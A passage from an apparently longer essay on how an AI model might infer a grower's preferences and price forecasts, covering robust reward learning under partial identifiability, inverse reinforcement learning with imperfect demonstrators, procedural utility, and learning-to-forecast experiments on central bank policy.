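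Producing 43 is like the trip to Chicago, since the grower wants that output only because of the price they expect. The dislike of effort is more like an ultimate preference. An assistant can therefore correct $p^e$ without taking a side in Regan's dispute, as long as it leaves $c$ alone. It should also leave a real dislike of change alone, even if it seems irrational.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises a more basic objection to reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. It argues that this practice pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. For the grower, this means assuming that there is a fixed $c$ beneath the forecasting errors. If the grower's willingness to work depends on how exciting recent prices have been, there may be no fixed $c$ to recover.

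Comparing $c$ across rising, falling and flat periods is a partial answer, because it could have shown that no fixed value of $c$ fits. It is a much weaker answer if the observer tried ten forecasting rules and kept the one that made $c$ look stable. The observer should choose the rule using some of the seasons and check whether $c$ is stable in the others.

People may also care about making their own decisions. Harsanyi proposed adding a *procedural utility* for free personal choice, which can make an option acceptable even if its outcome is somewhat worse. He was arguing against moral codes that regulate every detail of life, but the same term can be added for the grower. If making the decision is worth more than 169 to them, an assistant that takes it away leaves them worse off even when it is right about the price and about $c$. Offering the forecast avoids this loss because the grower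 still decides.

### When several explanations still fit

Suppose the observer has only one ledger entry, an output of 43. A grower with a $c$ of 2 who expects a price of 86 would produce that much, and so would a grower with a $c$ of 1.40 who correctly expects 60. At a price of 60, the best output is 30 for the first grower and 43 for the second. If an assistant chooses 43 for the first grower, the grower loses 169. If it chooses 30 for the second, the grower loses 118.

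Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst loss across all of them is smallest. For the grower, if $c$ could be anything from $c_1$ to $c_2$, that action is

$$q=\frac{p}{\sqrt{c_1c_2}}$$

With $c$ between 1.40 and 2, the formula gives an output of about 36, and the loss can't exceed 35.

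The size of the remaining loss shows whether the evidence is good enough to act on. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, an observer wants to know how much a simulated person, Alice, prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave everything from $-0.62$ to 1.02 possible. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An observer who used an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The safest estimate is still a poor basis for action, because the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

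Preparing for the worst case also ignores how plausible each explanation is. If other evidence makes the observer 90% sure that $c$ is 2, the output with the highest average payoff is about 31. A cautious assistant might still choose 36, but it would give up some average payoff to protect against an unlikely error. No worst-case choice is safe if the true $c$ lies outside the range because the observer left the grower's forecasting rule off the list.

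Offering the forecast can avoid the trade-off. A grower who expected 86 and believes the new forecast will cut output to 30. One who already expected 60 will stay at 43. Both then do what is best for them, and the observer can tell from the response which explanation was right. But the grower may not listen. Advice has a smaller worst-case loss than imposing an output of 36 only if a grower who expected 86 moves at least 55% of the way towards the forecast.

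An observer can sometimes narrow the range of possible reward functions without knowing the forecasting rule. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and keep the reward functions under which no demonstrator exceeds his or her limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and people who make different mistakes can rule out different reward functions.

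In one simulation, each demonstrator knew how to use only one of 20 portals on a grid. The inferred reward undervalued the truly best behaviour by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and only 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on noisy rationality barely improved with more demonstrators, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the behaviour most of them shared as a sign of what they wanted.

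Several seasons from one grower can serve in place of several demonstrators. In the first two seasons at a price of 60, the trend-follower produces 20 and then 43. Suppose the observer knows only that neither mistake cost the grower more than 200. The first output is compatible with any $c$ from 1.70 to 5.30, and the second with any from 0.94 to 2.06. Together they narrow the preference to between 1.70 and 2.06, because the two mistakes were in opposite directions. The safest output is now about 32, with a loss of at most 9.

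The result depends heavily on the limit. The two mistakes actually cost 100 and 169. If the observer had set the limit at 130, the range would have been 1.89 to 1.91, which is narrow but excludes the true value of 2. With a limit of 100, no value of $c$ would have fitted, and the observer would at least have noticed the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. For a grower, the limit also has to allow for bad luck, because nobody can foresee every price.

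### When help changes the rule

So far the assistant has treated the grower's forecasting rule as fixed, but an intervention can change which rule people use. An experiment by Assenza and colleagues shows this for a whole economy. They put 144 people, most of them undergraduates in Amsterdam, into 24 economies of six people, each lasting 50 periods. The central bank aimed for 2% inflation, and the four versions of the experiment differed only in how strongly the bank responded.

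| Rate rise per point of inflation | Inflation exploded | Kept swinging | Settled away from the target | Settled at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.005 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.015 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Under standard theory, the interest rate should rise by more than one point for each point of inflation, a condition called the *Taylor principle*. A response of 1.005 meets this condition, but half of those economies still exploded. In this model, higher expected inflation raises output unless the response exceeds about 1.01. Above that level, expectations of high inflation lead to interest rate increases that reduce output, and the lower output reduces inflation.

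A strong response therefore keeps reversing trends, so in the switching model people gradually stop extrapolating and the swings shrink. When Assenza and colleagues applied the model to one exploding economy, the weight on strong trend-following reached about 90%. In an economy with the strongest policy, the adaptive rule gained weight as inflation settled. These weights come from fitting the model, so they are weaker evidence than the outcomes in the table.

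Hommes concludes that, in general, policies that weaken positive feedback make people less likely to settle on trend-following. He cites further experiments by Hennequin and colleagues, in which prices strayed persistently from equilibrium even in some systems that most theories of learning classify as stable.

Little of this applies to advising one person. The central bank changed how inflation behaved, and therefore how well each rule worked for everybody. An assistant to one small grower has no effect on the price, so it doesn't change how well extrapolating works. Each group also faced a single policy throughout, so the results show that people under a strong policy didn't end up extrapolating, but not that people who already extrapolate would stop when the policy changed. Because participants only made forecasts, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted advice about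 what to do.

Advice can still change one grower's rule if the grower sees the assistant's forecasts come true, starts to rely on them, and perhaps stops keeping track of prices. This could be represented by adding "use the assistant's forecast" to the rules in the switching model, though nobody in these experiments had that option. Once the grower switched, the old $\phi$ or $g$ would no longer predict the grower's output, which is the Lucas critique on a small scale. The observer should record in the ledger when the advice began, fit the forecasting rule separately to the data from before and after, and check that $c$ hasn't changed.

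Advising many growers at once is closer to what the central bank did, because it can move the price. With negative feedback, a forecast of a high price would push the price down if everyone believed it. An assistant that serves a whole market therefore has to find a forecast that remains true after everyone acts on it, rather than predict what the price would have been without its advice. In the markets that Heemeijer and colleagues studied, 60 was such a forecast.
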